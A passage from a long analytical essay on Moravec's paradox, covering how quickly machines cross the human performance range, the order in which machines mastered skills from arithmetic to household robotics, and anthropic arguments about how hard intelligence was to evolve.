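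He next suggested that people play chess on hardware built for something else. Suppose a girl has a $5,000 gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It manages a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. The brain may be similar, which would fit Moravec's point that people are badly equipped for multiplication.

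On this account, the worst chess players are about as bad as anyone could be, because they simulate a chess-playing machine very inefficiently. The best players have learned to use much more of the brain's real power, and some say they simply see patterns on the board. The human range at chess would be very wide even though people have similar brains.

Alexander saw driving as a problem for this argument. Driving uses abilities that brains evolved to have, such as recognising objects and moving around them, so people should drive about equally well and machines should cross the human range quickly. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. The example is less damaging than he thought, because driving also requires newer skills, such as knowing traffic rules and judging what strangers will do at speeds no ancestor ever reached.

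A third explanation was that machines don't spend long at human level on any particular ability. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes and never get lost, but be much worse than people at coping with ice or animals on the road. Its average ability falls within the human range, although hardly any of its separate abilities do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, argues more generally against ranking all minds on a single line. It warns that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellent results on an IQ test don't guarantee ability elsewhere. This is another reason to speak of the human range only for a stated task.

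Alexander still found it strange that the average fell within the range of human scores so often. Task selection explains part of this, since people mainly compare themselves with computers on tasks where both have a chance of doing well.

Slow crossings are also easier to notice because they last longer. Suppose machines cross the human range in one year on half of all tasks and in 40 years on the other half, with starting dates spread evenly over time. At a random moment, there would be on average 40 slow crossings under way for every quick one. The tasks on which machines seem to stay near human level are therefore a poor sample of how long crossings usually take.

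### Brains of different sizes

Alexander's last explanation was that the human range really is wide, which would make Yudkowsky's drawing wrong. Perhaps a mouse scores 10 on some general scale, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Even the village idiot is far above a chimp, but a machine improving steadily would still spend most of its climb to Einstein's level within the human range.

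Alexander tried to check this with brain volume. In a sample of 46 adult European-American men, the smallest brain was 1,050 cubic centimetres and the largest 1,500. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. He judged that the gap between the largest and smallest human brains was about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimp's.

His own figures make the human gap somewhat smaller:

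- The largest human brain exceeds the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres.
- The smallest human brain exceeds the chimp brains by 550 to 775 cubic centimetres.

The spread among people is thus between 58% and 82% of the distance to a chimp. The spread looks even smaller if ratios matter more than differences. The largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest is between 2.1 and 3.8 times the size of a chimp's. Chimps also weigh a bit less than people, so some of the gap between the species may reflect body size.

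The sample includes only brain volumes, which are a weak proxy for intelligence, as the much larger brains of whales suggest. Alexander pointed out that most harmful mutations would probably make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so volume may underestimate how much people differ in intelligence. It could also overestimate the differences, since a man with a 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain isn't necessarily cleverer than one with a 1,050-cubic-centimetre brain.

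Adjusting brain size for body size doesn't solve the problem either. On one such measure, the encephalization quotient, mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimp score is five times the mouse score, and the human score is three times the chimp score, so the larger step by ratio is from mouse to chimp. By difference, the steps are 2 and 5, so the larger step is from chimp to human. These figures can support either drawing until someone gives a reason to prefer ratios or differences.

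### From the paradox to speed

Moravec's paradox suggests another reason machines might cross the human range quickly. If people are bad at evolutionarily recent skills such as mathematics, even the best human mathematician may be far below what is possible. A machine could then pass through the whole human range without reaching any limit.

Yudkowsky argued similarly that people are adapted to hunt deer and argue over the meat, not to do science. He compared Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly. Bostrom pointed out that people have dedicated brain machinery for vision but must use "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering, programming and business strategy. He thought a machine with specialised support for these fields would have a big advantage.

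In February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* extended the same reasoning from chess to all human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. This is a good answer where machines already outperform people, as in chess, but it doesn't show how much better than people a machine could be at running a company.

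The essay *How Smart Are Humans?* raises doubts about how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Humans may have achieved so much more than other animals mainly because they have language and can build up knowledge over generations. If people are otherwise perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, the gap in achievement does not show how far machines will surpass people, because language may be a gain that happens only once.

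One reader replied that people are new to research and "abysmal" at it, citing ReLU, a simple component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. A paper in *Nature* explained its benefits in 2000, but AI researchers ignored them for about a decade and adopted ReLU widely only by 2015. The essay's author asked by what standard this was abysmal. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have noticed the paper at once, but any real system has to choose which papers to read closely and will miss some that look obvious in hindsight. The ReLU example shows that researchers can do better, but not how much better.

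For old skills, the paradox implies the opposite. Erdil's account of heavy selection suggests that people may be close to the limit at seeing and moving. If so, machines should reach human level late and exceed it only slightly. A simple model shows how strongly the limit could affect timing. Suppose people score between 60 and 100 on two skills, and the best possible score is 1,000 on the recent skill and 105 on the old one. A machine starts at zero on both and each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the limit.

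| | Recent skill, limit 1,000 | Old skill, limit 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the weakest person | 7 months | 8 years |
| Time from the weakest person to the best | 5 months | 21 years |
| Highest possible score compared with the best person | 10 times | 1.05 times |

The human range is equally wide in both columns, so the difference in crossing time comes entirely from the assumption that machines improve faster when they are further from the limit. If they gained a fixed number of points a year, they would cross both ranges in the same time.

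Chess is a problem for that assumption. It is a recent skill, and there was plenty of room above the human champion, as modern programs have shown, but AI Impacts reports that programs took roughly forty years to climb through most of the human range. One reason is that early programs relied on searching through possible moves. Even with good methods for skipping bad lines, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about six. When computers doubled in power every two years, faster hardware alone let programs look one move further ahead about every five years, however far they were from the limit.

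The assumption about old skills is also doubtful. Heavy selection could have brought people close to the best that nerves and muscles can do, but machines use other materials. Bostrom gives the top speed of a nerve signal as 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Even if robots are late to match people at handling objects, as Moravec's paradox implies, they might soon afterwards do it much faster than people, because they wouldn't have to stop just above human level.

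### What each view predicts

Yudkowsky has since given up the idea of a one-month crossing. In 2025 he agreed that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from what looks like the village idiot's level to what looks like Einstein's. He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years at most, and that machines had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024. He hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein.

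The remaining views lead to different expectations:

| View | Expected crossing time |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's comparison | Shorter than the time machines needed to reach the bottom of the range |
| Grace's reply | Nothing follows from the similarity of brains; past games suggest decades |
| Brains built for other purposes | Long for recent skills, short for old ones |
| Uneven sub-abilities | Long for tasks with many parts, even if machines cross each part quickly |
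| A range that really is wide | Long for general intelligence, unless progress speeds up |
| Room for improvement, inferred from the paradox | Short for recent skills, long for old ones |

Two of these views start from the idea that people are badly equipped for recent skills but lead to opposite predictions. Alexander inferred that some people would use their brains for chess much better than others, so the human range would be wide and machines would cross it slowly. Those who argue from room for improvement think the whole range is far below the limit of possible performance and expect machines to cross it quickly. The slow crossing in chess favours Alexander's version, but it doesn't establish that the same is true of mathematics or programming, where machines learn in other ways.

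## Which skills machines have mastered first

Each explanation of Moravec's paradox implies an order in which machines should acquire skills, and engineers have produced about 80 years of results to compare with it. If Moravec and Erdil are right about evolution, machines should first master the skills that evolved recently, and last the ones that evolution selected for most heavily. If the obstacle is the one Polanyi described, the order should depend on whether people can state the rules of a skill and, where they can't, on how many examples a program has to learn from.

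A third explanation is feedback, which Narayanan used to contrast chess with law. After a robot wipes a table, somebody usually has to check whether it is clean. On this account, machines should be slowest to master skills whose success a computer can't check.

### Nine skills by date

The table gives the rough age of each skill and the year when a machine first met a particular human standard.

| Skill | Age of the human skill | Human level | Standard |
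|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Written numbers: about 5,000 years | 1940s | Faster and more accurate than any person |
| Checkers | Board games: about 5,000 years | 1994 | Took the world title |
| Chess | About 1,500 years | 1997 | Beat the world champion in a match |
| Object recognition | Imaging eyes: about 450 million years | 2015 | Fewer errors than a trained person at naming objects in photographs |
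| Speech transcription | Speech: at least 100,000 years; hearing is far older | 2017 | As few errors as professional transcribers on recorded phone calls |
| Fluent language | At least 100,000 years | 2025 | Passed for human in five-minute text conversations |
| Competition mathematics | Written proofs: about 2,500 years | 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Driving | Steering by sight: about 450 million years; cars: 140 years | About 2025 | Fewer serious crashes per mile than people in the same cities |
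| Household manipulation | Grasping hands: about 60 million years; stone tools: about 3 million | Not yet | As reliable as a person in an unfamiliar home |

The date when a machine mastered a skill depends on the standard used. The checkers program Chinook won the world title in 1994 only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill after six drawn games. Microsoft claimed in 2016 that its speech recognition program matched professional transcribers, with 5.9% of words wrong. IBM then found that more careful transcribers got only 5.1% wrong, and Microsoft's program reached that figure in 2017.

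The date for language comes from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time and had to say which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. But chatbots had been writing fluently since 2022, so a looser standard would give an earlier date.

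The standards for mastery also differ between skills. Machines had to match world champions at board games and some of the world's best teenagers at mathematics, but only an ordinary driver on the road. Chess programs could beat casual players in the 1960s, and programs could do mathematics as well as an average adult before 2025. If the standard were an ordinary person for every skill, several of the recent skills would therefore have earlier dates, which would help the evolutionary explanation.

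Narayanan's objection about task selection also applies here. Researchers tried hard to give machines all nine of these skills, so the table can't show whether the paradox holds for tasks in general. It can only help to choose between explanations of why machines mastered these nine in this order.

### Vision and language out of order

Object recognition fits the evolutionary explanation worst. It depends on one of the oldest skills in the table, but machines reached the standard for it before they reached those for speech, language or competition mathematics.

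Most of the progress in image recognition came quickly. ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs named the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if any of the program's five guesses was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. These cards suit the work because training a network is mostly simple arithmetic repeated on many numbers.

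In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks traces the network's design back to work that Kunihiko Fukushima presented in 1979, inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. The first layers detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat in the lower left corner will also recognise one at the top. Engineers had copied part of animal vision instead of leaving the network to learn everything. In this respect, a skill that evolved long ago may be easier to build than a recent one, because biologists can study many animals that have it.

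A supporter of the evolutionary explanation could reply that naming objects, like outlining them, is only a small part of vision. ImageNet's categories included 120 breeds of dog, and Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who set the human error rate of about 5%, had to practise telling them apart. When programs overtook him in 2015, they were partly beating him at a skill he had only recently learned. They had also needed far more labelled pictures than a child does.

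This defence is reasonable. But if seeing is hard and naming objects in photographs isn't really seeing, the theory's supporters have to specify in advance which parts of vision were heavily selected. Otherwise they can claim that any skill machines master was never one of the old, difficult ones.

Machines mastered language 28 years after chess, although both skills are recent by evolutionary standards. The theory does predict this order, because people have been talking for at least 60 times as long as they have been playing chess. But it wrongly predicts that language should come before object recognition. Large sets of labelled photographs existed by 2012, while fluent chatbots needed a large part of the text on the internet and computers powerful enough to learn from it.

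### Driving

Driving combines an ancient skill, steering around obstacles by sight, with modern traffic rules. Self-driving cars took a long time to get from trials to a public service. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson points out that Waymo's cars were on the roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

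In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The paper passed peer review, but its authors were assessing their own employer's product. It also covered too few miles to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had fewer than one over the distance studied. The cars also work only in cities that the company has prepared for. Brooks adds that people monitor such cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. Even so, Brooks, who is generally sceptical about robots, accepts that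 the public has come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis.

Machines mastered driving before grasping, even though steering by sight is several times as old as the grasping hand. This is a problem for a theory based on evolutionary age alone. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives a more practical reason. Small errors of position rarely matter when a robot is moving from place to place. It can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. A moving robot also has few contact forces to manage, and what it learns in simulation transfers more reliably to reality.

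Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and underwater inspection craft were in commercial use by early 2026, while most robotic work with hands was still confined to the laboratory. Driving may have come before housework because it mostly requires avoiding objects rather than handling them.

### Fifteen household tasks

In 2025, after the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had put robots through events such as kickboxing, Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, proposed a contest of household chores. It had five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task:

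| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange |
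| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson chose tasks he thought would be too hard for the usual method, learning from demonstration. In this method, a person steers the robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. He listed four weaknesses: robots had no sense of touch, they had little control of individual fingers, the person steering could not feel the forces on the robot, and movements were precise only to about one to three centimetres. Folding a towel requires none of the missing abilities, but he expected that using a key, or a knife in a jar of peanut butter, would require several.

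To win a medal, a robot had to do the task by itself in one uncut video at normal speed. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, when its robot got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025), by the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, describes the company's entries. Its engineers took an existing model, π0.6, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, and trained it further on each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, and the sock task needed about eight. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

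The company also gave the same training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. It completed none of the tasks and got an average of 9% of the way through. The nine hours were therefore enough only because π0.6 had already learned from a large amount of other robot data.

Some of the tasks differed from Holson's originals:

- The robot picked the key up from a table. In the original task, a person drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to turn the right key into position without putting it down.
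- The robot peeled the orange with a metal tool, because its gripper couldn't do it alone. The company acknowledged that this broke the rules and didn't count it as a success.
- The company didn't attempt the dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.
- For some tasks, the robot was fixed in place, although the contest was meant for mobile ones.

*Scientific American* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, but only ten seem to have met the rules. Holson's later list of unclaimed medals, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes the orange, the dress shirt and the self-closing push door. Of the other 12 tasks, IHMC Robotics had done one and another company, Sunday Robotics, had done the matched socks, which leaves ten. The eleventh task in the magazine's count is probably the orange.

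Physical Intelligence measured its own success rates, and nobody outside the company repeated the trials. A medal shows only that the robot succeeded at least once. At a success rate of 52%, a robot would complete three such tasks in a row about 14% of the time, if failing one task didn't affect the next. Some viewers also complained that the robots waved a sponge around without doing much cleaning, so Holson's second list includes wiping up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue.

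Rivière and Denain examined the entries as outsiders. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Rivière and Denain saw no evidence that it could open others.

Even with these reservations, the results surprised Holson, who had designed the test to be hard. He wrote that robots had done nearly all the tasks in three months, about 15 months sooner than he expected. That gap applies only to the hardest tasks, because he told Scientific American that he had allowed up to a year and a half for those and about eight months for most of the silver and gold ones. He admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense except vision. He had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are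 at least six years away.

He still sees reliability as a large obstacle. A different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

### Sprinters that can't hammer nails

By August 2026, humanoid robots could run 100 metres faster than any person had. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the best time at the World Humanoid Robot Games fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The best standing high jump rose from 0.96 metres to 3.40.

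Stopping was harder for the sprinting robots. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of them crashed into a padded wall on the first day of the races, and one caught fire. Only one team completed the 4 × 100-metre relay, in which large robots had to pass a baton on a track 2.1 metres wide.

The practical events give a better idea of what robots could do outside a laboratory, because people other than the robots' makers judged them. In the firefighting trial, each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. According to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026), three of the 12 teams that competed on the day finished. Rain and changing light disrupted some robots, and one that finished was slow by firefighters'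 standards and needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher.

Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes a more successful moment, when a robot in a mock restaurant picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the dial.

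Running and jumping are ancient skills too, so their age can't explain why robots mastered them before hammering. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes a similar contrast that speakers discussed at a conference in December 2025. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed a video of a robot skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it touched nothing except the ground. A person climbing stairs or picking up a bottle continuously uses vision to correct the movement.

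Robots climbed stairs before they did backflips, which isn't quite the order the slogan about backflips suggests. Honda's P2 robot climbed stairs in 1996, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas first did a backflip in 2017. Climbing unfamiliar stairs came later and remains difficult for many robots. A robot can practise a backflip on a flat floor until the movement works, and the floor will be the same next time. Stairs vary in height, depth and lighting, and a small mistake in placing a foot can cause a fall. Similarly, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that the head of one of the winning teams at the 2026 games considered the hardest part of the obstacle race to be controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceives.

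Indoor robots depend on their surroundings in the same way. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimated that warehouse picking robots are more than 99% reliable. In a commercial laundry, DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and customers accepted 99% of them. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% at harder items such as jeans. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and research on cooking simple meals was still at an early stage.

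Laundry and tidying were the only household tasks that robots had shown some ability to do in new homes. One of Physical Intelligence's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. In March 2026 the company announced a memory system for tasks lasting more than ten minutes, but a robot that can remember what it has done may still handle objects poorly.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

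Before Physical Intelligence published its entries, Brooks argued that humanoid robots wouldn't become dexterous by learning from video. He has a stake in the question because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He also works with Holson.

His argument starts with the successes of machine learning in speech and vision. Before a speech program learns from a recording, engineers usually cut the sound into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Vision programs likewise use cameras and image formats designed for human eyes. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back, so engineers don't know what a dexterous robot should learn from.

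Touch provides a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

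This is good evidence that people use touch, but it doesn't show that machines need it. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and lost feeling in them minutes before the test. A robot that never had touch might learn another method, and Physical Intelligence's robots did. Holson told Scientific American that a camera close to the gripper can show the rubber fingers bending or a knife pressing into the bread, and the model can estimate the force from those images.

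Brooks gave his best answer to a reader who mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently. He said she couldn't reach into a bag she can't see into, recognise several objects and pull out the right one, as many factory workers do all day. Cameras can replace touch only where they have a view. All the tasks that Physical Intelligence completed took place more or less in the open. The company did not attempt the one that required reaching inside a sleeve, though it said this was because of the gripper's width.

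Makers of humanoid robots may be starting to accept part of Brooks's view. He had criticised the company Figure for relying on video. In early 2026, the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* included Figure's description of a new system that uses touch sensors and cameras in the palms. In the company's demonstration, a robot made 61 movements in four minutes without help.

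Physical contact would be hard for robots to handle even with better sensors. Posa's *Physical Learning for Robotics*, a University of Pennsylvania project summary, identifies it as the main obstacle to matching even a toddler's dexterity. The force between a finger and a cup is zero until they meet and then rises abruptly, so a tiny error in position can completely change what happens next. This makes contact hard to learn, because most learning methods work best when small changes have small effects.

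Full-size humanoids also have a safety problem that smaller ones don't. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. When it loses its balance, its motors move the legs very fast to catch the fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking full-size humanoid.

### Scoring the three explanations

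To compare the explanations, we can sort the nine skills into the order that each one predicts:

| Explanation | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary optimisation | Arithmetic, checkers, chess, mathematics | Speech, language | Object recognition, driving, household manipulation |
| Unstatable rules and scarce data | Arithmetic, checkers, chess | Object recognition, speech, language, mathematics | Driving, household manipulation |
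| No automatic checking | Arithmetic, checkers, chess, mathematics | Object recognition, speech | Language, driving, household manipulation |

The middle group in the second row contains skills that people can't fully write down as rules but that already had many examples. Self-driving car companies had to collect their own examples, and robot makers still have to. The middle group in the third row contains skills that a computer can check once people have supplied the right answers.

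Each explanation then predicts which of two skills should come first when they are in different groups. Each explanation happens to have 26 such pairs. A pair counts as tied if the dated table puts both skills in 2025.

| Explanation | All nine skills | Without arithmetic, checkers and chess |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary optimisation | 19 right, 4 wrong, 3 tied | 4 right, 4 wrong, 3 tied |
| Unstatable rules and scarce data | 24 right, 0 wrong, 2 tied | 6 right, 0 wrong, 2 tied |
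| No automatic checking | 22 right, 2 wrong, 2 tied | 7 right, 2 wrong, 2 tied |

The evolutionary explanation predicts the order well over the whole period, but mainly because machines mastered arithmetic and board games first, which all the explanations predict. Among the six later skills, which machines acquired largely by learning from data, it does no better than chance, and three of its four correct predictions are that household manipulation would come last.

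The second explanation's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because anyone sorting the skills now already knows the dates. The number of examples available for a skill also depends partly on effort. ImageNet had so many labelled photographs because its creators paid people to label them. If somebody had paid for a similar collection of recorded hand movements in 2009, manipulation might belong in a different group. Changing a single date can also change the scores. Earlier comparisons by Waymo, over fewer miles, had already found fewer injury crashes. If driving were counted as reaching human level in 2023, the first two explanations would each get two more pairs wrong, and the third would get one more wrong.

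The same data can supply examples and let a computer check answers automatically. A language model trains by predicting the next word of existing text, and a computer can check each prediction immediately, even though it can't check whether a conversation went well. A labelled photograph likewise provides both an example and the correct answer.

Competition mathematics is a better test of the two explanations. Its answers are easy to check, at least when they are numbers or formal proofs, yet machines mastered it a decade after object recognition. Being able to check answers was not enough, because programs first needed a way to guess what to try, which language models learned from text. But the delay also reflects the much higher standard in mathematics, so this case is only moderate evidence against the third explanation.

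The gap between how well robots work in warehouses and in homes is harder to explain by evolution. Picking up a box in a warehouse and picking up a toy in a bedroom use the same ancient abilities of hand and eye, but robots pick up boxes commercially and toys mostly in demonstrations. Homes vary more than warehouses, so a robot needs more examples to learn to work in them. Evolution may still explain why people cope with both so easily.

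All three explanations put housework last, but the amount of practice that robots turn out to need could distinguish between them. If Holson is right that each step towards generality takes ten times as much data, nine hours of recordings for one task would become 9,000 after three steps and 90,000 after four. By LeCun's figures, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has learned many tasks in that time. If robots needed far more experience than this to match the child, that would support Erdil's claim that the brain has unusually good algorithms for old skills. A fair comparison would also include the robot data that π0.6 learned from before those nine hours.

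## Whether evolution's pace can be compared with engineering's

A speed is a distance divided by a time, so anyone who claims that machines evolve a million times faster than brains did is comparing two distances as well as two times:

ratio of speeds = (machine progress ÷ machine years) ÷ (evolutionary progress ÷ evolutionary years)

Moravec got his ten-million-fold figure by dividing only the years, 570 million by 65. That is correct if machines and nervous systems covered the same distance, because the distances then cancel. He assumed they had, since computers had gained about as many bits as brains had gained neurons. If machines had come only a hundredth of the way from worms to people, the ratio would be 88,000 instead of 8.8 million.

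Nobody has a scale of ability that works for worms, people and computers. Even with such a scale, comparing the pace of evolution with that of engineering would be fair only if both processes started from similar positions and worked on the same problem throughout. The 570 million years would also have to be typical of evolution rather than the result of luck.

### A process with no aim

Natural selection favours intelligence only where, on balance, it helps animals leave more descendants. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of the selection in our past also acted on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites.

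Moravec's 570 million years therefore include a lot of time when selection did little to improve intelligence. Older studies of fossils suggest that brains hardly grew relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, which was about a third of that period. If selection favoured intelligence for only a tenth of the 570 million years, the relevant period is 57 million years and the ratio drops to 880,000.

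Moravec wrote in 1976 that if evolution had produced several intelligent animals despite having no aim, people could expect to create intelligence "in short order". He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued similarly that since evolution produced human intelligence, we probably can too before long.

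Engineers can avoid some of evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. An engineer can abandon such a design, test for intelligence directly and arrange the tests in order of difficulty.

This is a good reason to expect a directed search to need less work than a blind one, but it doesn't show how much less. Shulman and Bostrom thought the work could be reduced by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25. They also noted that the argument depends on how good engineers are at solving problems, which no fact about evolution can establish. Someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

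### What our own existence can show

Moravec and Chalmers both assumed that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom question this by describing two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve by small steps from the first nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces them.

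Anyone who asks which of these is true must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. That holds even under Hard Intelligence, provided the universe is big enough for it to happen somewhere. Because of this observer selection bias, the fact that we evolved seems to be no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

The physicist Brandon Carter applied the same reasoning to the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) puts it in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. We were bound to find life in our planet's past whether its origin was easy or hard:

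P(life on Earth | easy) = P(life on Earth | hard) = 1

Evidence that is equally likely either way can't favour either side, so the probability that the origin was easy stays the same.

The paper adopts Whitmire's objection that Carter confuses old evidence with worthless evidence. Ten heads in a row suggest that a coin is biased, even after we know the result. Whitmire is right that a fact we already know can still count as evidence. But the coin example leaves out the most important part of Carter's argument, because somebody would have been there to see the coin land tails, whereas nobody is around to observe a planet where life never started.

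Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, and on tails a thousand, each in a numbered room. You know these rules and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and on tails only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two are equally likely afterwards.

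The choice greatly affects the evolutionary argument. Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't help us choose between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence if we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligences. Self-indication makes Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely relative to Hard Intelligence, because so many more beings like us would exist if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence, even if the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Self-indication is hard to accept as a way of learning from evolution because it makes the fossil record almost irrelevant.

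Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a compromise. They multiply the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of being that person out of everyone who does. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that Alice exists, but a larger total makes it less likely that she is the one doing the reasoning. Only the Welsh share of the total matters:

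probability of the evidence ∝ Welsh population ÷ (Welsh population + American population)

If Alice initially thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Her existence doesn't by itself favour a larger total, so the method avoids the automatic preference for crowded universes. Brewer and his colleagues used it to study life elsewhere and concluded that even life's early start on Earth is compatible with life being very rare.

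### Octopuses and crows

Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they don't have to share their planet with other intelligent animals. Intelligence outside our line of descent is therefore better evidence than ours of how easily intelligence evolves.

Shulman and Bostrom date the wormlike common ancestor of people and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago, rather than the billion years Moravec gave. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

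In slides that MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, has put online, Shulman gave three possible explanations:

- Evolving human-level intelligence is fairly easy once animals have nervous systems.
- Reaching the level of a crow or chimp is fairly easy, but the rest of the way to people is hard.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

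The last possibility would bring observer selection back in, because octopuses, crows and people would all have benefited from the same piece of luck. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An animal, like a chess program, can also be clever in a way that doesn't lead any further.

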